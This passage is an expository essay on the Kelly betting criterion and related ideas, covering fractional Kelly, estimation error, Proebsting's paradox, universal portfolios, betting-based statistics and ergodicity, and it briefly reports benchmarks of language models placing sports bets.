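Others have changed the problem. One version adds a steady reward for every period the company survives, so that a higher reward favours safety over dividends. Another prevents ruin by requiring shareholders to cover any deficit with new capital. A third, which Hansjörg Albrecher and colleagues returned to in 2025, keeps de Finetti's objective but limits the probability of ruin. This limit rules out a permanent barrier, which would make ruin certain, and the company must let its reserve grow beyond any fixed level if it survives.

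## How much should be staked when the odds are known?

De Finetti's company pays out its surplus and so keeps its reserve small. A gambler who leaves all her winnings in the game can instead try to make her money grow as fast as possible. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much she should stake.

Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings her the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets at even odds on equally matched teams. If the wire is always right, she should bet everything each time and double her money. If noise on the line makes it wrong 40 per cent of the time, betting everything still maximises her expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent a game. But she loses everything at the first wrong message, and one will eventually come. Kelly therefore considered a gambler who bets a fixed fraction of her current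 wealth on each game.

### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. A win pays b units for each unit staked. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with W wins and L losses, her starting wealth has been multiplied by

(1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L.

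The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Take the logarithm and divide by n, and the result is the average change per bet in the logarithm of her wealth. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, so this average approaches the growth rate

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f).

The same expression is the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. She therefore gets the fastest long-run growth by maximising expected log wealth one bet at a time. The slope of g is

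g′(f) = pb/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f).

At the maximum the slope is zero, so pb(1 − f) = q(1 + bf). Since p + q = 1, this simplifies to bf = pb − q, and the Kelly fraction is

f = p − q/b.

If pb is no greater than q, the bet has no expected gain and the best stake is zero. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the Kelly fraction stays below the chance of winning, however generous the odds.

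For an even-odds bet on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent. A gambler with 100 units bets 20. If she wins, she next bets 24 of her 120, and if she loses, she next bets 16 of her 80. Her growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2 per cent a round, which doubles her money roughly every 34 rounds. The table compares other stakes on the same coin.

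| Share of wealth staked | Growth rate per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 240 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 450 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 749 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 437 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 78 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 3 |

The growth rate rises from zero to a rounded peak at a stake of 20 per cent, then falls to zero at about 39 per cent, nearly twice the Kelly fraction. Beyond that it falls faster and faster, towards minus infinity as the stake approaches 100 per cent. All these bets have a positive expected gain, but a win and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel. Together they turn 100 units into 96 at a stake of 20 per cent, and into 84 at 40 per cent. Each such pair loses a fraction of the bankroll equal to the square of the stake, so at high stakes these losses outweigh the gains from winning more often than losing.

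The mathematician Edward Thorp used Kelly's rule in blackjack and later in the stock market. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) describes how a gambler's wealth behaves around the critical fraction, the share of wealth staked at which long-run growth is zero. If she stakes less than this, her wealth will eventually pass any given level and stay above it. If she stakes more, her wealth tends to zero. If she stakes exactly the critical fraction, her wealth keeps swinging between arbitrarily high values and values arbitrarily close to zero.

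### What Kelly proved about information

With even odds, the Kelly fraction makes 1 + f equal to 2p and 1 − f equal to 2q. If logarithms are taken to base 2, the maximum growth rate becomes

1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had derived this expression eight years earlier as the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. A perfect wire carries one bit per game and doubles the gambler's wealth each time. A wire that is right 60 per cent of the time carries 0.029 bits, which is the growth rate of 0.0201 in different units. A wire that is right half the time carries no information, so she has no reason to bet. Shannon's theorem gave the transmission rate a practical meaning only for suitably coded messages. Kelly showed that the rate also measures the channel's value to a gambler, even though no code is involved.

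His result extends to races with many runners. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide her whole wealth among the runners in proportion to their chances of winning, and ignore the posted odds. On the 60/40 coin, she would put 60 units on heads and 40 on tails. Heads would return 120 units and tails 80, the same as if she had staked 20 on heads and kept the rest. When the posted odds are wrong, she can make money even without a wire, and the wire then adds its transmission rate to her growth rate.

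Kelly chose the logarithm because the logarithm of wealth adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it, and not to describe how much the gambler values money. In his example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should bet on whatever has the highest expected gain, because his winnings add up instead of multiplying.

### Breiman's theorems

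Kelly proved that a gambler who follows his rule eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. He didn't settle whether this also holds against players who vary their stakes with time or past results. Breiman answered that question in 1961 with theorems in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that cover such strategies too.

One group of results compares the fortunes of a Kelly bettor and a rival who start with equal wealth and bet on the same tosses. In each round, the rival's expected growth is no higher than the Kelly bettor's. If these shortfalls add up without limit, the rival's wealth shrinks towards zero as a share of hers. If their total stays finite, as it does for a rival who soon settles on the Kelly fraction, the ratio of the two fortunes converges to a positive number. Breiman's proof also shows that the rival's wealth divided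 by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1 after any number of rounds, so the rival has at most a one in ten chance of ever being ten times as rich as she is.

Breiman's other main result is that no strategy reaches a sufficiently distant goal in a shorter expected time than Kelly's, apart from a technical exception that does not affect coins with rational probabilities. As the goal gets more distant, the expected delay from using any other strategy approaches that strategy's total shortfall in growth divided by the Kelly growth rate, so sitting out one round delays the goal by about one round on average. On the 60/40 coin, a Kelly bettor needs about 343 rounds on average to multiply her money by 1,000, and a player who always stakes 10 per cent needs about 459.

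These theorems are about the long run, which can be very long. Thorp compares stakes of 2 and 1 per cent on a coin with p = 0.51, where 2 per cent is the Kelly fraction. After 10,000 tosses the Kelly bettor has about a 69 per cent chance of being ahead of the 1 per cent bettor, and the chance reaches 98 per cent only after about 160,000. In a short game, the Kelly fraction can be wrong for a player with a fixed target. For example, a player who has ten tosses to turn one unit into 1,024 can succeed only by staking everything on every toss.

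The theorems do not prove that everyone should want the fastest growth, even over a long game, and the economist Paul Samuelson was a prominent critic of Kelly's rule. But Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, credits Kelly and Breiman with showing what distinguishes Bernoulli's logarithm from other measures of what money is worth to its owner.

### Betting with borrowed money

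An investor can stake more than she owns by borrowing. Her leverage L is the ratio of the assets she holds to her own capital. Let μ be the yearly return on the assets in excess of the interest rate. Let σ be their volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return.

Over a short period her capital changes by a small proportion x, and ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Apart from interest, the average of x is proportional to Lμ and the average of x² to L²σ². Her growth rate above the interest rate is therefore

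Lμ − L²σ²/2.

The first term grows in proportion to leverage and the second with its square. Growth is highest at L = μ/σ², where it equals μ²/(2σ²), and returns to zero at twice that leverage. The formula is also a good approximation for small bets. For the 60/40 coin, μ/σ² is 0.208, close to the exact Kelly fraction of 0.2.

Thorp applies the formula to the S&P 500 index of American shares, using rough historical estimates of an 11 per cent return, a 6 per cent interest rate and 15 per cent volatility. The best leverage is 0.05/0.0225, or 2.2, which gives a growth rate of 11.6 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent without borrowing. At a leverage of 4.4, the investor's capital would grow at 6 per cent, no faster than in Treasury bills. If borrowing costs 8 per cent, the best leverage drops to 1.3 and the growth rate to 10 per cent.

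The formula assumes that prices never jump and that the investor adjusts her holdings continuously. In October 1987 the index fell by 23 per cent in one day. At a leverage of 2.2 she would have lost about half her capital, and at any leverage above 4.3 she would have lost all of it and owed money. Thorp's figures gave a best leverage of 6.2 for shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, but Thorp advised against using it because real prices can change suddenly.

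### Deep losses and fractional Kelly

An investor who takes such jumps into account and maximises expected log wealth will avoid any leverage at which one of them could wipe her out. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize can make up for even a one in a billion chance of losing everything. If there is a minimum bet, a Kelly bettor can still be ruined in practice when her capital falls below it, though Thorp notes that this risk is negligible if the minimum is small compared with her starting capital.

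The rule protects much less against losses that stop short of zero. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers an even-odds bet that wins 99 per cent of the time. The Kelly fraction is 98 per cent, so a single loss takes 98 per cent of the bettor's wealth. In 252 bets, she has a 92 per cent chance of at least one such loss. Six wins in a row would more than restore her wealth, but only if she can live on a fiftieth of it in the meantime and keep betting.

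The method behind Lundberg's bound also gives the chance of a deep loss. The logarithm of wealth rises and falls like an insurer's reserve, so the task is to find a power R for which wealth^(−R) is a martingale. For the 60/40 coin and a 20 per cent stake, R is 1, because the expected value of 1/wealth is multiplied each round by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

The chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth is then at most x^R. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) prove this bound for bets in general in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*. A Kelly bettor therefore has at most a 50 per cent chance of ever losing half her starting wealth. On this coin the true figure is between 40 and 50 per cent, because the losing bet usually takes her somewhat below half. The exponent at the Kelly optimum is 1 for any distribution of returns, according to *Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments*.

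Many gamblers and investors stake only part of the Kelly fraction. If wealth changes continuously and uninvested money earns no interest, someone who stakes c times the Kelly fraction keeps a share c(2 − c) of the maximum growth rate. Her chance of ever falling to a share x of her starting wealth is

x^(2/c − 1).

| Multiple of the Kelly fraction | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing 90% |
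|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| ½ | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1½ | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Staking half the Kelly fraction, known as half Kelly, gives up a quarter of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. Staking one and a half times the Kelly fraction gives up just as much growth and raises that chance to nearly 4 in 5. A player who cares about growth and safety therefore has no reason to overbet. Thorp reports that, in his experience and that of many blackjack players, most people strongly prefer something near half Kelly. Half Kelly also leaves some room for error if the odds are worse than the player believes.

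All these chances are for losses from the starting wealth. Losses from the highest wealth so far are more likely, because each new peak is a new starting point with the same chance of a fall. A Kelly bettor who plays for ever is therefore certain to lose half of her peak wealth at some time. The same is true at half Kelly, although it usually takes longer.

Busseti and colleagues propose choosing an acceptable risk first and then maximising growth within that limit. Suppose the gambler with the 60/40 coin wants less than a 10 per cent chance of ever losing more than 30 per cent of her starting wealth. Their bound requires R to be at least 6.46, because 0.7^6.46 is 0.1. The largest stake that meets this condition is about 5.4 per cent of her wealth, a little over a quarter of the Kelly fraction. It gives her just under half of the maximum growth.

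For a single bet of this kind, their method amounts to choosing a suitable fraction of Kelly. With several bets at once, it can also change how the money is divided among them, and in their simulations it produced faster growth than fractional Kelly for the same risk of loss. *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026) examines bets on events such as races, where only one outcome can win. When the bookmaker takes a cut and the Kelly bettor doesn't back every outcome, the risk constraint changes how much she stakes but not which outcomes she backs.

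### How people bet on a favourable coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) tested whether people find a sensible stake on their own. They gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes, long enough for about 300 flips. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Players could bet any amount in their account on either side, and kept their final balance up to a maximum. They knew there was a maximum, but learned that it was $250 only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

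In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who steadily staked 10, 15 or 20 per cent of her balance on heads had about a 95 per cent chance of reaching the cap. At 5 or 40 per cent, the chance was about 70 per cent. Among the real players, 21 per cent reached the maximum, defined as finishing with at least $200. Another 28 per cent went bust, finishing with less than $2. A third of all players, including those who went bust, ended with less than they started with. The average payout was $91, compared with nearly $240 for the steady strategies.

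The average bet was 15 per cent of the player's balance, which would have been a good stake if players had kept to it, but their bets swung between too small and too large. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip, which gave them a 40 per cent chance of ruin even if they bet on heads. Quite a few thought it best to raise their bets after losses, as roulette players do when they double up. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly.

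Some of the large bets may have been reasonable. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) points out that players have wealth outside the game. Losing $25 is far from losing everything, so even someone who maximises expected log wealth may stake more than 20 per cent of the game balance, and sometimes all of it. The cap weakens this defence. A player who stakes everything needs three straight wins to get from $25 to $200, and has a 22 per cent chance of getting them. The players did not know the size of the cap at first, though, so they could not have made this calculation exactly. Outside wealth cannot explain the bets on tails, which lose money on average. Forty-one players made at least one such bet, and 29 made more than five.

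## What changes when the odds must be learned?

Haghani and Dewey told their players the odds. Most gamblers and investors must estimate the odds from past results, and any error in the estimate affects how much they stake.

A coin lands heads with probability 0.55, and a bettor may bet on heads at even odds. If she knew the probability, she would stake the Kelly fraction of 10 per cent, and her wealth would grow by about 0.5 per cent a round. Instead, she watches 20 flips and uses the share of heads as the probability in the Kelly formula. If she sees 13 heads, she estimates 0.65 and stakes 30 per cent, and her wealth then shrinks by about 1.6 per cent a round. The chance of seeing 13 or more heads is about one in four.

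| Heads in 20 flips | Chance | Stake | Growth per round | Growth at half that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 41% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 18% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 16% | 20% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 13 | 12% | 30% | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 14 | 7% | 40% | −4.5% | 0.0% |
| 15 or more | 6% | 50% or more | −8.9% or worse | −0.7% or worse |

Her wealth grows only if she sees exactly 11 heads. Averaged over all samples except 20 heads, it shrinks by about 1.1 per cent a round. A sample of 20 heads, which has a 1 in 156,000 chance, would lead her to stake everything. The share of heads matches the true probability on average, but she bets only when it looks favourable, so her average stake when she bets is about 25 per cent of her wealth, two and a half times the Kelly fraction.

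Small errors in either direction cost about the same growth, but large errors do not. A bettor who underestimates the coin can at worst stay out and forgo 0.5 per cent a round, while one who overestimates it can lose at any rate at all. (If she could bet on tails too, a sample with few heads could also lead her to overbet, on the wrong side.)

Halving every stake in the table raises the average growth rate from −1.1 per cent to about +0.1 per cent. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, worked out how far a bettor should shrink her stake to allow for estimation error, and their shrunken stakes did better than the unadjusted Kelly stake in simulations and on data from tennis betting. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) reports the greatest returns from a method that guards against errors in the estimated probabilities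 and that bet much less than standard Kelly.

Designers of automated traders also bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which trades in prediction markets, stakes a quarter of it because the agent's probability is an estimate. According to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), most implementations of Kelly's rule use some fraction of the full stake. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) still describes estimation error as an open problem. It offers a partial remedy by proving that in a simple market, where the price can move to only two values at each step, adding an option to the portfolio can protect a Kelly investor from this error.

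### The Bayesian bettor

A Bayesian bettor starts with a range of possible values for the coin's probability, gives each a weight, and updates the weights after every flip. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, derived the best stakes for such a bettor when she maximises expected log wealth. For an even-money bet the result is short. If p is uncertain, her expected log growth from a stake f is the average over p of

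p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Since p appears only as a multiplier, average log growth depends only on the mean of p. A log bettor therefore stakes 2 × mean − 1 of her bankroll, as if she knew that the mean was the true probability. She stakes 10 per cent on the next flip whether she is certain that p is 0.55 or thinks that 0.35 and 0.75 are equally likely.

This seems to contradict the case for shrinking, and *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on Baker and McHale to argue that the full Kelly stake is too large whenever there is any uncertainty. The two results concern different estimates. In the table, the bettor's estimate is the raw share of heads. A Bayesian's mean already combines that share with what she believed beforehand. Suppose her earlier belief carries as much weight as k flips, half of them heads. After h heads in n flips, she stakes

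(2h − n)/(n + k),

which is the raw Kelly stake multiplied by n/(n + k). With k = 2, which corresponds to treating all probabilities as equally likely at the start, 13 heads in 20 lead to a stake of 27 per cent, and her wealth still shrinks. With k = 20 she stakes 15 per cent, half the raw amount, and with k = 100 she stakes 5 per cent. In both of these cases her wealth grows. How much she shrinks therefore depends on her prior belief, and she shrinks less as evidence accumulates. One of the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly* makes a similar point, that the argument supports a fraction that varies with uncertainty and not a constant one.

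Betting a constant fraction of the Kelly stake also has a Bayesian interpretation. Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, shows that staking c times the Kelly fraction is the same as staking the full Kelly fraction using a weighted average of one's own estimate (weight c) and the probability implied by the odds (weight 1 − c). At even odds, a half-Kelly bettor who estimates a 0.65 chance of winning stakes the same as a full-Kelly bettor who estimates 0.575. Averaging in the odds makes sense if the bookmaker may know something the bettor does not.

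### When a stake buys information

The results of coin tosses and races are public, as are share prices, so a bettor learns as much by watching as by betting. She has no reason to stake more just to learn. But a lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if she makes the loan.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2, and a bettor may bet on heads at even odds. The mean is 0.45, so the Kelly stake is zero. If she can watch the flips for free, she should watch and start betting only if the coin proves to be the 0.7 coin. But if she sees the result only when she stakes at least 1 per cent of her wealth, and she applies the Kelly formula one bet at a time, she never bets and so never learns. A 1 per cent stake lowers her growth by about 0.1 per cent a round on average. Twenty such bets would nearly always reveal which coin she has, and if she finds that it is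 the 0.7 coin, she can then grow her wealth by 8.2 per cent a round. Over a long game, paying for the information is clearly worthwhile, though a bettor whose budget may run out during the trial faces the harder survival bandit problem.

### Proebsting's paradox

In the examples so far, the odds stay the same while the bettor learns, but in practice they often change before the outcome is known. Todd Proebsting, a computer scientist, sent Thorp an example in which such a change seems to make a Kelly bettor stake too much.

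A bettor believes that an event has a 50 per cent chance. At odds of 2 to 1, she stakes 25 per cent of her wealth. Before the event, someone offers her 5 to 1. If she had received this offer at the start, she would have staked 40 per cent. Now she should stake 30 per cent of her remaining cash, or 22.5 per cent of her original wealth, according to a version of the formula in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) that allows for existing bets. Her total stake is then 47.5 per cent, although part of it is at the worse odds.

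Thorp extended the example to a series of offers at 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on, with the bettor staking a quarter of her remaining cash each time. After ten offers she has staked 94 per cent of her wealth on one event. If the offers never stop, her stake approaches everything she has, which Kelly's rule is supposed to prevent.

Zambrano's resolution is that the second offer makes her poorer. Her old bet pays 2 to 1 when anyone can now get 5 to 1, so she could get rid of it only at a loss of 12.5 per cent of her original 100 units. She is in the same position as a bettor with 87.5 units of cash who receives the 5 to 1 offer for the first time. That bettor stakes 40 per cent, or 35 units, and ends up with 52.5 units if she loses and 262.5 if she wins. The original bettor ends up with the same amounts.

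The calculation also assumes she doesn't consider that she might be offered better odds later. If she knew at the start that there was a 50% chance of a later 5 to 1 offer, her best stake at 2 to 1 would be zero.

Zambrano proves that a bookmaker who knows a Kelly bettor's fixed beliefs can design a series of offers that leads her to stake almost all her wealth for almost no expected growth. Half Kelly has the same problem, as does any other rule that maximises a risk-averse bettor's expected utility under fixed beliefs. The bettor is safe only if her confidence falls fast enough as the odds improve. By the tenth of Thorp's offers, the odds are 1,024 to 1, but the bettor still believes that the event has a 50 per cent chance. In one of Zambrano's examples, a bettor averages the logarithms of her own probability and the probability implied by the odds. If she starts from 50 per cent, she never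 stakes more than about a fifth of her wealth, whatever the series of offers.

### Knowing more than the market

How accurate does an estimate have to be? When the bookmaker takes no cut and the bettor spreads her money in proportion to her beliefs, *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) gives the answer as a difference between two errors:

growth rate = error of the odds − error of the bettor.

Each error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected value of ln(true probability/forecast probability), which is zero only for a perfect forecast. For the 0.55 coin at even odds, the error is 0.005 for the odds and 0.021 for an estimate of 0.65. The difference, 0.016, is the loss of 1.6 per cent a round.

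When a bettor estimates a coin's chance of heads from n flips, her typical error is about 1/(2√n). If she can back either side, she needs about 100 flips before her estimate is as good as the bookmaker's. She would need about 400 if the coin's advantage were half as large.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can bet successfully against real odds. Five leading models from early 2026 each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League football season five times. They received decades of match data, built their own forecasting programs, and bet from a bankroll scaled to £100,000. Their goal was to make the bankroll grow as fast as possible over the long run. They had to place at least one bet on every match day, but it could be as small as a penny.

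All five models lost money on average, from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Of the 25 runs, 3 made a profit and 6 lost everything. The main cause was poor forecasting. On the bets they placed, every model's probabilities were less accurate on average than the market's. The bookmakers' margin of about 5 per cent added to the losses. Under these conditions no staking rule can make a forecast profitable, so a bettor does best to stake almost nothing. One GPT-5.4 run concluded this from its own results and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

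Poor staking made the losses larger. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule in its reasoning, but in 7 runs the model wrote code for the rule and never used it to bet. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 accidentally staked 98 per cent of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. Runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11 per cent on average, compared with 70 per cent for runs that never adapted. All the runs used the same season, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern.

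Other experiments found large differences in how models size their bets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 per cent of games when every bet was $10, and in 5 to 72 per cent when they could choose any stake from $5 to $100. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Grok staked more when it was more confident, while Claude tended to do the opposite, putting larger sums on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. Those bets usually lost. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) used a play-money market and found that models were right in 89 per cent of their bets of 10,001 to 40,000 coins, which suggests that their stakes carry information about their confidence. However, bets that win that often can still lose money overall if the odds are short enough.

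### Universal portfolios

The information theorist Thomas Cover showed in 1991 that an investor can do without probability estimates. His method, the universal portfolio, works as if the investor had divided her money equally among a huge number of managers. Each manager keeps a different fixed mix of assets and rebalances to it every round. Managers who do well come to hold a larger share of the money, so the portfolio moves towards the mixes that have worked best.

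With a coin at even odds, a manager always puts a share x of his money on heads and the rest on tails. After h heads in n flips he has multiplied it by 2^n × x^h × (1 − x)^(n−h). The best manager in hindsight is the one with x = h/n. Averaging over all values of x from 0 to 1 gives the investor's own wealth, and the best manager's wealth divided by hers comes to

(n + 1) × (the probability of exactly h heads in n flips, if the chance of heads is h/n).

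A probability is at most 1, so she never falls behind the best manager by more than a factor of n + 1. For m assets the factor is at most (n + 1)^(m−1). The best manager's wealth can grow exponentially, while this factor grows only like a power of n, so its effect on growth per round shrinks as n increases. With the coin, it lowers her growth by at most 0.7 per cent a round over 1,000 rounds and at most 0.09 per cent over 10,000. The 1,000-round bound is still larger than the whole growth advantage of the 0.55 coin.

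The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chooses. It assumes that trading is free and that the investor's trades do not move prices. The best fixed mix can also be a poor benchmark. If heads and tails strictly alternate, no fixed mix makes a profit, while a bettor who notices the pattern can double her money every round.

For the coin, Cover's investor places the same bets as a Bayesian who treats every probability of heads as equally likely at the start. Her worst result after 20 flips is to be left with 27 per cent of her money, which happens when ten flips land heads and ten land tails. A bettor who takes the share of heads so far as the probability of heads stakes everything on the second flip, because after one flip that share is either 0 or 1. She keeps staking everything on the same side and is ruined the first time the coin lands on the other.

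### Learning without a learning rate

Many machine learning programs improve by adjusting a number in small steps. After each round, the program calculates which direction would have reduced its loss and moves the number that way. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each step. If the rate is too small, the program takes too long to reach a good value, and if it is too large, the program overshoots. The best rate depends on how far away the best value is, which nobody knows in advance.

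Orabona and Pál (2016) removed the learning rate in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* by treating online learning as a betting game. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money, and the current value of the parameter it is learning is its stake. The slope of the loss determines the coin's outcome, where +1 means the parameter should increase and −1 means it should decrease. In round t, the program bets a fraction of its money equal to the sum of the past outcomes divided by t.

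Suppose the best value is 10 and the program starts at 0. Every outcome is +1 at first, so its imaginary money and its stakes grow together. The program moves through 0.5, 1, 1.9, 3.5 and 6.6 to 12.4. This overshoots 10, so the next outcome is −1, and the program loses most of its money and drops back to 1.3. The guarantee therefore covers only the total loss over many rounds. The program's regret, its extra total loss compared with the best fixed value in hindsight, grows roughly with the distance to that value times the square root of the number of rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds for any sequence of convex loss functions (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) whose slopes stay within a known limit.

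Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) lists later uses of the method, including training deep neural networks. In all of them the wealth is only a number in the program's memory, so losing most of it does no lasting damage.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Betting can also measure evidence. To test whether a coin is fair, a statistician starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the flips at even odds, choosing each stake before she sees the outcome. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth never rises above one unit, so by the argument that limited Breiman's rival, she has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. If she reaches 20, she can therefore reject the claim that the coin is fair, with at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting it when it is true. She may check her wealth after every flip and stop whenever she likes, which would invalidate many standard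 tests.

In the long run, betting the Kelly fraction makes her wealth, and so her evidence against a fair coin, grow fastest. If she knew that the coin was either fair or had a 0.6 chance of heads, she would need about 150 flips of the biased coin to reach 20 units. If the alternative were a 0.55 chance of heads, she would need about 600.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, extended the method from testing one value to estimating an unknown average. An imaginary bettor bets against each possible value of the average, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), a 95 per cent confidence set contains the values against which the bettor has less than 20 units. The observations must lie between known limits and have the same expected value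 given all earlier observations, but can otherwise follow any distribution.

After 13 heads in 20 flips, a statistician who spreads her bets as Cover's investor does has 0.64 units left from betting against the claim that the coin is fair. Her 95 per cent confidence set for the probability of heads runs from about 0.33 to 0.90. An ordinary 95 per cent interval, valid only if she had fixed the number of flips in advance, runs from about 0.41 to 0.85. Both ranges include 0.5, the probability at which her best stake is zero.

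## Why can the average grow while almost everyone loses?

A player who knows the exact odds can still bet badly by relying on a misleading average. In the game of 50 per cent gains and 40 per cent losses, the player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, so heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, used these numbers to argue that expected wealth is a poor guide to what happens to one player over time.

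### The mean, the median and the winners

One toss multiplies expected wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. The tosses are independent, so after n rounds mean wealth is 1.05^n times the starting wealth. A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Median wealth therefore falls by 10 per cent every two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round.

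| Rounds | Mean wealth, starting from 100 | Median wealth | Share of players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 7 | 24% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |

To be ahead, a player needs heads on more than 55.7 per cent of her tosses. In a long game the share of heads settles near 50 per cent, so few players manage it, and after 1,000 rounds only about 1 in 7,000 is ahead. Baumann and colleagues describe the share of players ahead as shrinking from 25 per cent after two rounds, but it rises to 50 per cent after three. A player needs two heads to be ahead after two rounds, and two are still enough after three, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.6 is 1.35. The share returns to 50 per cent after five and seven rounds, but never after that.

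The mean keeps growing because of a few extremely lucky players. Suppose someone picks one dollar at random from the total wealth of a huge number of players and looks at its owner's record. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Steiner, Robson and Samuelson, 2022) shows how to calculate the typical record by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its effect on wealth. Heads gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and tails 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the owner has typically had heads on 0.75/1.05, or 71 per cent, of her tosses. The share of players with such a record shrinks by about 9 per cent a round, but each one's wealth grows by about 15 per cent a round, so the mean grows by 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, players with at least 71 heads make up about 1 in 62,000 of all players and hold more than half of all the money.

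The average wealth of an ordinary-sized group of players is therefore unlikely to reach the mean. If 1,000 people play 100 rounds, there is about a 65 per cent chance that none of them gets more than 66 heads. In that case their expected average wealth is about 18 times the start, instead of 131 times. The group size needed to come close to the mean grows exponentially with the length of the game. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, find a similar effect in expected-utility maximisers, whose choices over long horizons generally depend on arbitrarily unlikely events.

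A player can make the game profitable by staking less. If she stakes a share F of her wealth each time, her growth rate is

½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) shows that her growth rate is highest at F = 0.25, the Kelly fraction. Her wealth then grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. At F = 0.5 it stops growing, and a player who stakes everything is betting four times the Kelly fraction. But her expected wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.05F each round, so staking everything maximises it however many rounds she plays. Economists disagree about whether she should care about the growth rate or some expected value.

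### What ergodic means

Let X(t) be a quantity that varies by chance from round to round. It is ergodic if, with probability 1,

[X(1) + X(2) + … + X(T)]/T → E[X(t)] as T grows, for every t.

The left side is the time average of a single run, and the right side is the ensemble average at one time t. Since the left side has only one limit, the two can be equal at every t only if the ensemble average is constant. Wealth fails this test in the coin game, and in nearly every model of growth, because its expected value grows. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore look at changes in wealth instead.

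The same sequence of tosses can be applied in two ways. In the additive version, a player who starts with 100 coins gains 50 for every head and loses 40 for every tail, however much she has. The expected change per toss is always 5 coins. By the law of large numbers, her average change over a long run also approaches 5 coins, so the changes are ergodic.

In the multiplicative version, the changes in wealth are not ergodic. The expected change is 5 per cent of expected wealth, which grows every round. But one player's average change is her final wealth minus her starting wealth, divided by the number of rounds, and this approaches zero because her final wealth approaches zero.

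Taking logarithms solves the problem. Heads always adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to the logarithm of wealth, and tails always subtracts 0.511, whether the player is rich or poor. These changes are independent and have the same distribution in every round, so the law of large numbers applies to them as it did to the additive game. Their time average and their expected value are both

(0.405 − 0.511)/2 = −0.053,

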